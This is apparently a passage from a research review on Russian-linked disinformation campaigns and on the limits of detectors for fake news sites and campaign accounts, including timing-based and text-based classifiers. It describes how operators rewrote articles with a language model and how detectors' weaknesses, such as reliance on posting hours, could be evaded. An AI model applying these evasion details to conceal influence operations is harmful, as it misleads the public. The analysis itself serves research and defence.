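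The operators imitated the *Post*'s layout much more carefully than its prose. "Sleepy Joe Doesn't Go" is an unlikely headline for the real newspaper, and a detector trained on writing style might well have flagged the article. This is one piece of evidence that campaigns don't always make the low-effort stylistic changes that work so well in laboratory rewriting. A detector that used the page's design or the byline as a sign of reliability would have misjudged the article, but anyone who compared the web address with the real one could have seen that the page was a copy.

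Doppelganger also ran sites that didn't copy another site's design. One of them, Cropmarket Chronicles, posed as a farming publication for Texas but mostly published political stories based on real events, with headlines such as "South Texas Resident Sentenced For Human Smuggling". It apparently reworked a report by the American broadcaster NPR about discrimination against Black farmers, and it copied outright an article from *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper. An Instagram account linked to another of the sites attracted followers with memes, some with over 500,000 views.

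Researchers had been documenting the fake sites since 2022, but the strongest evidence of who ran them and why came from the Social Design Agency's files. The FBI obtained records, including notes from strategy meetings with Kremlin officials. The aim stated in one planning document was to escalate internal tensions in countries allied with the United States. Zhou and colleagues had left intent out of their definition of unreliable news because they couldn't determine it. Investigators could determine the intent behind these sites, but only by reading the organisers' records.

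Campaigns have continued to imitate news outlets. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes a pro-Russian group that had been experimenting with AI while mimicking ABC and Politico.

### Republishing on a large scale

The Pravda network relies much more heavily on copying. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network. *Portal Kombat* (2024), its report, describes 193 websites that produced no original content and copied posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, articles from Russian news agencies, and notices from local institutions. Five sites aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, or about 340 per site per day.

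Few people seem to have visited the five sites, which averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. That is about three visits per article if they were still publishing at the summer's rate. The network kept growing anyway. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) counts more than 150 sites publishing in over eighty languages, with the Russian news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti among the top five sources. Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media, gives a total of more than 3.7 million items.

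These sites copy TASS reports and Telegram posts, so an article is only as accurate as its source, and labelling it true or false means judging that source's report. VIGINUM found many inaccurate or misleading accounts of the war in Ukraine, but the network's older sites, which cover Russian and Ukrainian towns, mostly carry items about sport, festivals and official events.

Repetition is a much better clue to the campaign, but dataset preparation usually removes it. Verma deleted duplicates from ISOT, and Verhoeven and colleagues deleted duplicates and news aggregators from NELA. These deletions make a test fairer, but a detector that learns from single, unique articles cannot use the fact that one text appeared on twenty sites in a day.

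VIGINUM found the network by following technical links from a single website, pravda-fr.com. Four other sites shared its IP address (the number that identifies a server) and page code, and had similar names. VIGINUM then found 41 sites aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine through a shared icon and neighbouring IP addresses, and another 147 through further searches of IP addresses. The texts provided some supporting evidence of their origin. One article called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column", apparently because software had translated her surname from Russian.

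A story from February 2026 shows how repetition can also mislead a fact-checking program. Twenty of the network's sites and nine Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". They cited an article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station. DFRLab concluded that the call probably never took place, because neither government had mentioned it and no other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet had reported it. A program with web search would have had to account for this lack of confirmation and trace the many supporting pages to a single article.

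### Genuine articles as cover for a few inventions

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site and had a staff of invented journalists. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Its operators used it to launder invented stories, publishing them there so that other people could cite what looked like a news outlet. The best-known story claimed that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the United States Congress repeated it.

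The site ran just over a dozen such stories, or about one article in 1,500 if there were 15 and each ran as a single article. The other articles seem to have been there mainly to make the site look real. Until September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their site's name. These sources also publish falsehoods, so the invented stories may not have been the only false ones.

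On 20 September, the operators began using a language model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The rewrites kept the original facts, people and quotations but changed the wording and slant. Notes that the model left in some articles reveal parts of its instructions, such as to favour Republicans and take a cynical tone about NATO. The operators also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

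The DCWeekly operators started with articles from established outlets and made them more partisan, which is almost the reverse of the laboratory experiments in which a language model makes fake news sound like CNN. A detector that reacts to slanted language might flag the rewritten articles even though their facts could be correct.

After it started using the language model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed at the same time. They also infer that the site covered a wider range of topics, but their main measure is how many topics an average article mixes, not how many the site covers. In a survey of 880 Americans, the rewritten articles about Ukraine were about as persuasive as the earlier copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

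AI rewriting made the copying harder to trace. Searching for a sentence from an article turned up the original for early articles but nothing for later ones. The researchers could still match many rewritten articles to their sources because the operators had reused the sources' pictures or videos on the same day. The BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site in December 2023, and within months several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers from other American cities.

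Neither common labelling method would describe DCWeekly well. Article-level labels would mark most of its accurate reports as real. A publisher-level label would mark all 22,889 articles as fake. That is useful for blocking the site, but it would train a detector to treat reworded Fox News reports as a sign of falsehood.

### Invented stories with staged evidence

Some campaigns rely on fabrications that a fact-checker can disprove. The clearest example is Storm-1516, a Russian campaign named by Microsoft. A 2025 report by VIGINUM for its parent body, SGDSN, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. The yacht story is among them, so DCWeekly seems to have served the same campaign.

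Of the 77 operations, 35 attacked Ukraine and its leaders. The other 42 attacked Western politicians, elections and the Russian opposition. One story claimed that Zelenskyy had bought Adolf Hitler's mountain retreat. Another came with a forged invoice for a €4.5 million Bugatti that his wife had supposedly bought in Paris. VIGINUM believes that more than half of the operations used amateurs hired to read a script while posing as whistleblowers or to record voice-overs. Others used deepfakes, which are synthetic videos or recordings of real people.

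An operation typically has three stages. In 45 cases, a disposable social media account first posted a video containing the accusation. In at least half of the cases, a news outlet, usually in Africa or the Middle East, then published an article about the accusation, probably for money. *The South African* admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to run a story that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. Finally, influencers and fake news sites spread the story and cited the outlet as their source. More than 290 of these sites belonged to a network called CopyCop, whose sites otherwise publish mainly press articles reworded by AI.

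The first operation had a follow-up. In August 2023, a supposed journalist named Mohammed al-Alawi claimed that Zelenskyy's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property at an Egyptian resort. In December, a man posing as his brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering him for making the claim. Egypt's interior ministry issued a denial.

A detector that could judge truth would be very useful against stories like these, especially since one verdict can cover every copy. For example, CopyCop published a false allegation of sexual assault against Tim Walz, the 2024 Democratic vice-presidential candidate, on more than a hundred domains.

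Getting the first verdict is harder, especially for a program that reads only text. An article that says a Nigerian newspaper reported an allegation is literally accurate if the newspaper did report it. A program that searches the web may find that newspaper and treat it as independent support. Human fact-checkers found other kinds of evidence. They discovered that a woman posing as a Cartier employee in New York was a student who had lived in St Petersburg. In another case, the operators forged an article from *The Independent* and dated it later than the video in which it appeared.

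The accounts that post the accusations may also look harmless at first. A supposed freelance journalist called Jules Vincent began posting about the environment on X on 15 November 2023. His video alleging that Zelenskyy and the financier George Soros planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine appeared twelve days later. Until then, a detector looking for false claims could have found nothing wrong with the account.

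### Accurate stories that mislead

The influence of accurate content is easier to measure outside campaigns. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged stories that might still discourage people from getting COVID-19 vaccines. They ran experiments to measure how headlines changed people's willingness to be vaccinated, used the results to predict the effects of 13,206 links, and combined those predictions with data on how many Facebook users had seen each link.

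Flagged stories did more damage per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories reached so many more users that their estimated total effect was 46 times as large. Some of the most widely seen were reports of rare deaths after vaccination, including a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection. The death was real, but many readers could infer that the vaccine caused it, which nobody had established. The story resembles the reference letter in Søe's example, which misleads through true statements.

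The figure of 46 depends on a model that extends experimental results to thousands of untested links, and it concerns intentions to vaccinate, not actual vaccinations. The *Tribune* also wasn't running a disinformation campaign. Still, the study shows that someone who wanted to discourage vaccination could have a large effect by promoting accurate stories from respectable newspapers. A perfect detector of falsehood would let these stories through, and arguably should, since removing them would suppress legitimate reporting.

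### What the labels would have to record

The examples below show how the answers to three labelling questions come apart.

| Item | Is the content true? | What is the publisher's rating? | Is it part of a campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real local story reposted by KansasDailyNews | Yes | That of the local outlet it links to | Yes |
| Opinion piece on the copy of the *Washington Post* | Mostly impossible to verify | None, unless the program mistakes it for the real *Post* | Yes |
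| Accurate report that DCWeekly rewrote | Largely yes | None until somebody rates the site | Yes |
| Story about Kenyan workers in *The South African* | No | That of *The South African* | Yes |
| Post by someone who believes the yacht story | No | None | No |

Fake news datasets contain answers to one of the first two questions, and those answers aren't enough to work out the last column. A platform that wants to stop false stories needs the first answer and should act on the last two rows, while one that wants to stop campaigns needs the last answer and should act on the first four.

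Sometimes a campaign can be detected only by comparing accounts. On 21 May 2016, two Facebook pages, "Heart of Texas" and "United Muslims of America", drew opposing crowds to an Islamic centre in Houston. Tian and Rizoiu recount that the IRA ran both pages from St Petersburg. The announcements were accurate in that the protests took place, and someone who read only one page would have seen a political group calling a demonstration. The evidence of deception was that the same organisation ran both pages, which is why some classifiers look for patterns across accounts instead of analysing single posts.

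### Which campaigns investigators catch

Case reports cover only campaigns that somebody has found. Many of the discoveries described above depended on mistakes or cost-cutting, such as shared servers, a reused icon or instructions left in an article. Several Storm-1516 operations used YouTube accounts created on the same day, which suggests that the operators had bought them from one supplier. A campaign that paid for separate servers and checked its articles before publishing would be harder to find, so the known cases probably over-represent careless operators. The known cases also depend on where investigators look. All the campaigns in this section are Russian, and most of the evidence concerns material aimed at Europe and the United States.

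This selection may also lead the reports to overstate how much campaigns rely on falsehoods, because journalists and fact-checkers are more likely to investigate a fabricated scandal about a president than a feed of accurate crime reports. Nobody can measure the size of this bias without a sample of campaigns that investigators missed.

Investigators can also accuse the wrong people. Global Voices' *In the fight against pro-Kremlin bots, tech companies are suspending regular users* (2018) found that Reddit had removed four accounts from its list of 944 and lifted their bans within about a week. One belonged to an American living in Georgia, in the Caucasus. The other three belonged to one person who used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and the article suggests that the VPN and the multiple accounts triggered Reddit's system. Four errors in 944 is a low rate,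 but it includes only the errors that Reddit corrected in that week.

Identifying a campaign is easier than establishing who ordered it. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) lists several explanations of who is behind Storm-1516. Microsoft calls it a likely offshoot of the IRA. The US Treasury sanctioned a Russian organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 election, and VIGINUM noted that this organisation may produce Storm-1516's content. These explanations may all be partly right. A platform can often act without knowing who is responsible, because it only needs to know that the accounts are deceptive and work together.

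Future reports may also cover a smaller share of campaigns. Axios reported that by August 2025 the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with companies. If governments and platforms then disclose fewer campaigns, that won't necessarily mean fewer exist.

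## Tests on accounts from disclosed campaigns

Platforms' lists of removed accounts probably over-represent careless operators, as case reports do, but they allow a more direct test because they label accounts by whether they belonged to a campaign, which fake news datasets don't. Researchers can train a detector on some of the listed accounts, along with ordinary ones, and count how many of the remaining listed accounts it finds.

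Twitter began publishing such lists in October 2018, together with everything the accounts had posted. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* combines the archives for 2007 to 2021 and counts 23 operations, 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets. Twitter included accounts whose activity it believed it could reliably attribute to a government or state-linked actor, but did not disclose how it identified them. Reddit's list is much smaller, with 944 suspected Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts. By 2026, Tian and Rizoiu could recover the activity of only 146, of which 96 had posted enough to use.

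### Choosing the ordinary accounts

The archives contain only campaign accounts, so researchers have to find ordinary accounts for comparison. Which accounts they choose can affect the score as much as the detector does.

For example, one of the disclosed campaigns originated in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates and targeted Qatar. Suppose a researcher compares its accounts with randomly chosen Twitter users. Few random users write about Qatar in Arabic, so a detector that flagged everyone who did would score well. In a real Arabic discussion of Qatar, it would flag everybody. If the comparison accounts had used the same hashtags on the same days as the campaign, the detector would have to rely on something other than language and topic.

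Researchers at Indiana University built comparison sets of this stricter kind for several campaigns. They found other accounts that had used the operators' hashtags on the same dates and collected up to 100 tweets from each. Even these sets may contain undiscovered campaign accounts.

### Following a campaign from month to month

*Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) is the founding study of how well such detectors transfer. It compared Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaign accounts on Twitter, and Russian ones on Reddit, with random samples of American users, some of them politically engaged. According to GlobalSpec's *Machine learning can hinder foreign influence campaigns in social media, study shows*, the campaign data covered 8,000 accounts and 7.2 million posts from late 2015 to 2019.

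The detector classified single posts using features a person can interpret, such as the number of words, whether a link led to a news site, and how the post related to other material from the same period. Alizadeh and colleagues trained and tested it month by month on five tasks, which included distinguishing campaign activity from ordinary activity and finding campaign posts in a different data release or on a different platform.

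The features worked well overall, though Venezuelan activity was the easiest to detect and Russian activity the hardest. A detector trained on one month of a campaign's activity could usually detect the same campaign the next month, but it did worse on months further ahead. Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs* (2020) adds that the method works only if somebody has already identified recent activity by the campaign, and that the combination of features that identifies a campaign changes over time and between campaigns.

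This decline is faster than in most of the news experiments. Established outlets keep their house style for years, while a campaign can change its subject in a month. Detectors also performed poorly when moved to another platform. According to Tian and Rizoiu, Alizadeh and colleagues reported a macro F1 of 0.60 for detectors trained on Twitter posts and tested on Reddit posts, which is not far above guessing.

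### An older method on newer campaigns

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023) tested a method that looks for linguistic cues to deception. Addawood and co-authors, who published it in 2019, had developed it on Russian accounts from around the 2016 American election. It excelled on that campaign but did worse on more recent ones from Egypt and the Emirates, Ecuador and Venezuela. Luceri and colleagues conclude that existing methods lose accuracy on new campaigns.

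The experiment doesn't quite show this, because Luceri and colleagues trained the method separately for each campaign, using earlier tweets, and tested it on later tweets from different accounts. The drop therefore can't come from applying rules learned on Russian accounts to Venezuelan ones. It could mean that linguistic cues work better for detecting the Russian campaign.

It could also come from the comparison accounts. For the three newer campaigns, these were the Indiana sets, whose members had used the campaign's hashtags. For the Russian campaign, they were people who had tweeted about the American election, excluding anyone who had retweeted a Russian troll. That exclusion removed many of the ordinary users who would be hardest to tell apart from the trolls.

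The average scores are also hard to interpret. The older method averaged 89% precision, 97% recall and an AUC of 0.68. The precision and recall probably describe the detection of ordinary accounts, because the AUC would have to be above 0.9 if they described the detection of campaign accounts. Ordinary accounts make up between 80% and 98% of each test set, so a program that called every account ordinary would have an average F1 of 92.4% for that class, close to the older method's 92.8%. The AUC is the safer figure, and 0.68 is modest.

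Luceri and colleagues also tested whether Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, could tell if a single tweet belonged to an influence campaign. It did no better than chance. When the prompt included a long definition of such campaigns, the model output "true" for nearly every tweet. These poor results are unsurprising, since a single campaign tweet may be an accurate news headline or a joke.

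The model did much better on whole accounts after fine-tuning. Its average AUC was 0.76 when it used the text of an account's posts and 0.91 when it used the account's hashtags, links and mentions of other users. But hashtags and links are often specific to a campaign, and here the training and test accounts came from the same one. A detector that relies on the websites one campaign shared may perform poorly on a campaign that shares different ones. To guard against this, *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compares how often campaign accounts and ordinary users share each web domain, and removes the domains that are too specific to the campaign before training the detector.

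### Accounts from unseen campaigns

Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2024) report the strongest transfer results in *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation*. They studied 19 campaigns from Twitter's archives and built a detector with an F1 of 97.8%, which found up to 94% of the accounts in campaigns it was not trained on.

Saeed and colleagues tested their detector in two ways. First, they cross-validated it on 500 accounts from a Russian or an Iranian campaign and 500 ordinary accounts, so the campaign accounts used for training and testing came from the same campaign. Then they trained it on one campaign at a time and ran it on the other 18. After training on the Internet Research Agency's accounts, it flagged 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns. That was the best of the 19 results, and detectors trained on very small campaigns did poorly.

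A transfer rate of 94% would be remarkable in the fake news experiments, where detectors often did no better than guessing on an unfamiliar dataset. The difference may be partly because campaigns share tools and habits. Saeed and colleagues found that post-scheduling services sent about 30% of an average campaign's tweets. Several campaigns used an app whose name differed from "Twitter for Android" only by an extra space. Unrelated campaigns also posted identical inspirational quotations.

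The detector used 45 features in four groups. Used alone, basic facts about the account, such as its age, language and number of followers, gave an F1 of 96.3%. Posting hours gave 88.9%, writing style 87.4%, and the apps an account used only 64.2%. The suspicious apps were the study's most distinctive finding, but they contributed little to the detector's accuracy.

One of the two most influential features was how often an account mentioned other users. The campaign accounts averaged 9.06 mentions per tweet, compared with 0.63 for ordinary accounts. But the campaign tweets averaged only 15 words, so nine mentions would take up more than half of an average tweet. The campaign tweets also came from Twitter's archive, while the ordinary tweets came from its search service. If the difference in mentions comes partly from how the data were stored or counted, the detector could have learned to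 tell the two sources apart. The same artefact would appear in all 19 campaigns, so the detector would seem to transfer from one campaign to another.

The other influential feature was the share of retweets. Saeed and colleagues describe heavy retweeting as typical of campaigns, and in one campaign retweets made up 78% of the messages. On average, though, the campaign accounts retweeted less than ordinary users (16% of the time compared with 31%).

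To estimate the false alarm rate, the team ran the detector on 629 other randomly chosen users. The version trained on IRA accounts flagged 11 of them (1.75%), and most other versions flagged none. Because the sample is small, the true rate for the IRA version could be from about 0.9% to 3.1%.

The team then looked for new campaign accounts among 2,696 that had posted through the app with the extra space in its name. The detector flagged 116. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge they have no definite proof against any of these accounts. The result also fits poorly with their view that only malicious actors used such apps, since the detector left 96% of the accounts unflagged. Either it missed those accounts, or using the app is weaker evidence of malice than it seems.

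### Flagging people for their language

A detector may wrongly flag ordinary speakers of a language if that language is more common among the campaign accounts in its training data than among the comparison accounts. In the Russian data that Luceri and colleagues used, about 27% of the trolls' tweets were in Russian, while the comparison users were people who had tweeted about an American election. A Russian tweet in that dataset is probably a troll's, so a detector could score well by flagging accounts that tweet in Russian. This may partly explain why the older method did so well on the Russian campaign.

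Two of the 45 features used by Saeed and colleagues' detector are the language of an account and the language of its profile description. Only 26.7% of the ordinary accounts were English-speaking, while the share in the campaigns ranged from very low to nearly all. The team recognised that this could bias the detector, so they tested it on campaigns with different mixtures of languages. Those tests show whether the detector misses campaigns in some languages, but not whether it wrongly flags ordinary users who speak those languages.

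A low overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose that 31 of the 629 ordinary users wrote in Arabic and that all 11 false alarms were among them. The overall rate would still be 1.75%, but the detector would have flagged more than a third of the users who wrote in Arabic.

The study doesn't break down its false alarms by language, but the words most typical of the 116 flagged accounts suggest that some may have belonged to ordinary users. Two of the words were Arabic forms of "God". Saeed and colleagues suggest that the accounts may have been exploiting religious feeling, but both words are also very common in everyday Arabic, so the detector may simply have flagged people who write in it. Ordinary women's rights campaigners would also use two other terms on the list, the Spanish word for equality and "8m", a common abbreviation for 8 March, International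 Women's Day.

A better test would compare campaign accounts with ordinary accounts in the same language and conversation, and report the false-positive rate for each language. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) came closer by taking campaign accounts from a collection of tweets about the 2020 American election. Most of the accounts belonged to operations linked to Iran, Cuba and Uganda, but 90% of their tweets were in English.

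### Detecting campaigns by their working hours

A detector that reads no text can't respond directly to language or subject. In a November 2026 study, Tian and Rizoiu test how well such a detector works. It uses only the time of each action and whether it was a post, a reply or a repost. They reason that an operation's staff keep the same routine even when they write different things for different audiences.

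They trained detectors on 2,042 IRA accounts and 1,220 ordinary accounts on Twitter, and then tested them on Reddit without giving them any labelled Reddit accounts. The test set contained the 96 usable IRA accounts and between 161 and 168 ordinary accounts with similar levels of activity. For comparison, they did the same with detectors that read the text. All the scores below are AUCs:

| Detector | Trained and tested on Twitter | Trained and tested on Reddit | Trained on Twitter, tested on Reddit |
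|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (text) | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.812 |
| XLM-R (text) | 0.989 | not reported | 0.764 |
| BLOC (actions and pauses) | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.918 |
| Full timing and action profile | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.938 |

The detectors perform almost equally well within a platform and differ only when the platform changes, so a conventional test would have given no reason to prefer timing to text. Tian and Rizoiu also rebuilt Alizadeh and colleagues' detector, which scored 0.743 on the transfer test. The text detectors don't fail completely, since they still rank a campaign account above an ordinary one about three quarters of the time or more.

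Timing's lead over text is less certain than it appears in the table. Tian and Rizoiu tried two kinds of classifier on the timing profiles and reported the better result. A profile based on hours and weekly schedule beat the text detector MPNet by 0.095 with one kind of classifier, but by only 0.046 with the other, which is too little to rule out chance.

### What carries over from Twitter to Reddit

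Tian and Rizoiu then tested each group of features separately:

| Features used | AUC on Reddit |
|---|---|
| Share of activity in each hour of the day | 0.924 |
| Weekday pattern and concentration of activity | 0.793 |
| Length of gaps between actions | 0.718 |
| Posting volume | 0.665 |
| Mix of posts, replies and reposts | 0.951 |

The detector transferred between platforms mostly because of the hours at which accounts were active. On both platforms, the IRA's accounts were busiest during Moscow office hours, while ordinary accounts spread their activity more widely across the day. The pattern was easy to learn, since a detector trained on 2% of the Twitter accounts still reached an AUC of 0.90. A detector trained on Reddit and tested on Twitter also reached 0.90.

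The IRA's accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less than ordinary users on Reddit, so posting volume did not carry over as a signal between the two platforms. Before the researchers matched the accounts for activity, a score based on posts per day had an AUC of 0.125 on Reddit, so it usually ranked an ordinary account as more suspicious than an IRA account.

The mix of actions has the highest score in the table, apparently by coincidence. The IRA's Reddit accounts mostly started threads, while the ordinary accounts mostly commented. Detectors trained on the action mix of three different operations all scored 0.94 because they had learned to treat original posts as suspicious. One trained on a Chinese operation had learned the opposite and scored 0.06. The results could have been quite different with another set of ordinary Reddit users.

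The detector may have partly learned to recognise a time zone from the hours when accounts post. Tian and Rizoiu acknowledge that their ordinary Twitter users come from a mostly Western, English-heavy collection, and someone who posts during the day in Moscow, Baghdad or Nairobi keeps much the same hours as the IRA. Those hours are useful evidence against an account that claims to belong to a Texan, but not against one that openly belongs to a Kenyan. A comparison with ordinary Russian users would show how much of the signal comes from organised work rather than geography.

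Ordinary institutions also keep office hours. The Reddit users whom the detector wrongly flagged were typically four times as active on weekdays as at weekends, compared with 1.1 times for the others. Tian and Rizoiu also ran a version of the detector on Telegram channels. It flagged 67% of 91 channels with Telegram's verification badge, but only 43.5% of 23 channels that shared sources with Iranian news agencies. These groups have no reliable labels, so the percentages aren't error rates, but they suggest how many legitimate organisations could look suspicious.

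### Why timing doesn't identify the operation

A detector that relies on Moscow office hours will also respond to anyone else who works at about the same time. Tian and Rizoiu trained a detector on the posting hours of an Iranian operation whose working day overlapped with the IRA's. It ranked the IRA's Reddit accounts above ordinary ones with an AUC of up to 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a detector trained on the IRA's own hours under the same conditions. Detectors trained on Chinese and Venezuelan operations, which kept other hours, reached at most 0.74 and 0.56, respectively.

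Models of the order and spacing of actions had the same limitation. Each was trained on one Twitter operation and ranked the accounts of every other operation above ordinary accounts almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.96. But when each model was used to rank its own operation's accounts above those of the other operations, its AUC was between 0.24 and 0.80. The model trained on Venezuelan accounts usually gave IRA accounts higher scores than Venezuelan ones, because it had learned to recognise organised posting, which the operations have in common.

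The operations differ enough in their posting hours that a detector given labelled examples from two of them could tell them apart with an AUC of at least 0.91. An investigator who already has accounts from both can therefore compare them, but a high score from a detector trained on one operation doesn't show who runs an account. This is partly an advantage for a platform that only wants to find deceptive accounts, because a detector trained on one operation may also find another.

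Comparing accounts provides information that single accounts don't contain. On Telegram, channels that forwarded material from the same sources also published original posts in the same ten-minute windows more often than expected from their weekly posting patterns. But a cluster of cryptocurrency advertisers was just as synchronised as the channels linked to Iranian media. News outlets also publish at the same time when they react to the same event, so synchronised posting doesn't establish deception.

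A routine can change over time. In the Chinese operation, the average account's six busiest hours contained 55% of its activity up to 2017 and 99% in 2019. Operators could also change their pattern deliberately, because the scheduling services that Saeed and colleagues found in most campaigns can publish a post at any hour. A Moscow office could post during business hours in Texas without anyone working at night. Tian and Rizoiu leave deliberate evasion to future work.

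### Finding accounts through known trolls

*TROLLMAGNIFIER* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021) instead looks for Reddit accounts that interact with ones the platform has already identified as trolls. It is based on the theory that accounts under the same control reply to each other and share the same links. Its nine features include the proportion of an account's comments that appear under posts where known trolls also commented.

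TrollMagnifier was trained on 335 troll accounts from Reddit's list and 335 ordinary ones. The ordinary accounts had all commented on a troll's post or published a post with the same title as a troll's. This was sensible, because with randomly chosen ordinary accounts, the detector might have learned to flag anyone who had ever replied to a troll. In cross-validation, TrollMagnifier had an F1 of 97.8%.

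Saeed and colleagues then ran the detector on 53,763 accounts that were connected to the trolls in one of these two ways, and it flagged 1,248. They checked the flagged accounts for four further signs of a troll: the account had been suspended or deleted, it had deleted posts, it was created on the same day as a known troll account, or it used one of ten words typical of the trolls. They found at least one sign in 824 accounts, or 66%. But the ten words include "people", "money" and "news", and without the word test the share falls to 54% at most. Ordinary users also delete posts, so even this figure doesn't measure precision.

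To estimate how many trolls TrollMagnifier missed, two members of the team read the posts of 20 accounts it had not flagged. At least one of them thought that two of the accounts looked like trolls. The study mistakenly calls this a false-negative rate of 10%. A false-negative rate is the share of trolls that the detector misses, but this 10% is the share of unflagged accounts that are trolls. If 10% of the roughly 52,500 unflagged accounts were trolls, TrollMagnifier would have missed about 5,250 and found at most 1,248, a recall below 20%. Twenty accounts are far too few to establish this, and the readers were looking for inflammatory or insincere posts, which many ordinary people also write.

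Xiao and Mayer repeated the study with data and code from its authors and reproduced the published accuracy. Of the six features in the files they received, only one, based on comments under posts where trolls had also commented, consistently gave an accuracy above 60% on its own. Most of the others were no better than chance. Weak features can still help in combination, but the detector seems to rely mainly on whether an account appears in the same discussions as known trolls. The files had no account names, so Xiao and Mayer couldn't check whether the flagged accounts looked like trolls.

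They call the detector's target tautological, because in practice a troll is defined as an account that behaves like the known trolls or interacts with them. TrollMagnifier also needs a new list of known trolls for each campaign, and its designers acknowledge that it can't discover kinds of behaviour that the listed trolls don't show.

### More accounts like those already caught

Some detectors work outside their training data. An AUC above 0.9 on a different platform, with no labelled examples from it, is a success, and so is finding most of the accounts in unfamiliar campaigns, if that result holds up under stricter comparisons. The signals that transferred best came from how operators work, whereas many fake news detectors depend on the style of particular publishers.

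But platforms had already caught every campaign account in these tests. Xiao and Mayer point out that the published lists rest on heavy manual investigation, often with information outsiders never see. If Twitter found accounts partly because they posted at the same hours or used the same apps, a detector based on those features will flag the same accounts, and its score will be weak evidence of how well it detects campaigns that avoided such patterns. Detectors trained on publisher ratings have a similar problem.

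Campaign accounts are also far more common in the test sets than on a real platform. They made up half of the data in Saeed and colleagues' cross-validation and more than a third of Tian and Rizoiu's Reddit test. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a campaign, a detector with 94% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.75% would be correct for roughly 5% of the accounts it flagged. The best timing detector caught 74% of the IRA's Reddit accounts at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary ones, so at the same one-in-1,000 rate, about one in 70 of its flags would be correct.

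A detection threshold chosen on one platform may also fail on another. When Tian and Rizoiu applied a threshold chosen on Reddit to Twitter, the detector flagged 99% of the ordinary accounts. An operator who moved the detector to a new platform would need a sample of ordinary accounts from that platform to set a new threshold, even though the detector's ranking of accounts had transferred without any labels.

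These detectors are therefore most useful after an investigator has found part of a campaign. The investigator can then search accounts that post the same links or join the same discussions as the known ones, and check each result by other means. Campaign accounts are much more common in that group than across the platform. None of these studies tests the much harder task of searching every account on a platform without any known members of the campaign.

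## Trials on live content and the practice of platforms

A detector meant to search a platform without a list of known culprits needs a live trial, in which it runs on new content as it appears and people check what it flags. Few researchers have attempted one. In the 248 papers that Xiao and Mayer surveyed, researchers tested fewer than 10% of the methods on current data and fewer than 5% in real time. Yet about 70% of the papers that reported performance claimed over 80% accuracy on at least one task. About 30% of the papers on checking single claims justified automation by saying that human fact-checking is slow, but only one of the methods in that group was tested in real time.

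Live trials take a lot of work because new content comes without labels. Someone has to check the flagged items by hand, as well as unflagged ones to find out what the detector missed.

### Live searches for fake news websites

*Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector meant to recognise disinformation websites without reading their articles. It used 33 features of a site's domain name, registration, security certificate and hosting. Compared with authentic news sites, disinformation sites tended to have newer registrations, cheaper registrars and novel domain endings such as ".news". Both groups often had words like "herald" or "tribune" in their names, so those words only helped to separate both from sites unrelated to news. Many of the features exist before a site publishes anything, so a detector could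 in principle flag it before its first story appears. Some are also hard to disguise. For example, a site can't have a long registration history unless its operator plans well ahead or buys an old domain.

In the laboratory, the detector sorted about 1,650 sites into disinformation, authentic news and other sites, with an AUC of 0.95 for disinformation. The team then ran it for five days on 1,326,151 sites drawn from feeds of new domains and certificates and from links on Twitter and Reddit. To check the results, they labelled 300 sites that had appeared on Twitter, 100 from each class the detector had assigned. Only 5 of the 100 sites it had classified as disinformation actually were. With a sample of 100, the true precision could be between about 2% and 11%. The trial also found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

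Hounsel and colleagues suggest three causes for the poor result. Most websites have nothing to do with news, and most news links on social media lead to authentic outlets, so false alarms can easily outnumber hits. Disinformation sites may also have changed since the ones in the training data were set up. Finally, the detector may have learned to recognise inactive sites. Only about 34% of the disinformation sites in the training data were still active, compared with all of the authentic news sites, and the team had to reconstruct the features of the inactive ones from archives. A detector that relied on this difference would have scored well in the laboratory but been useless for finding new disinformation sites.

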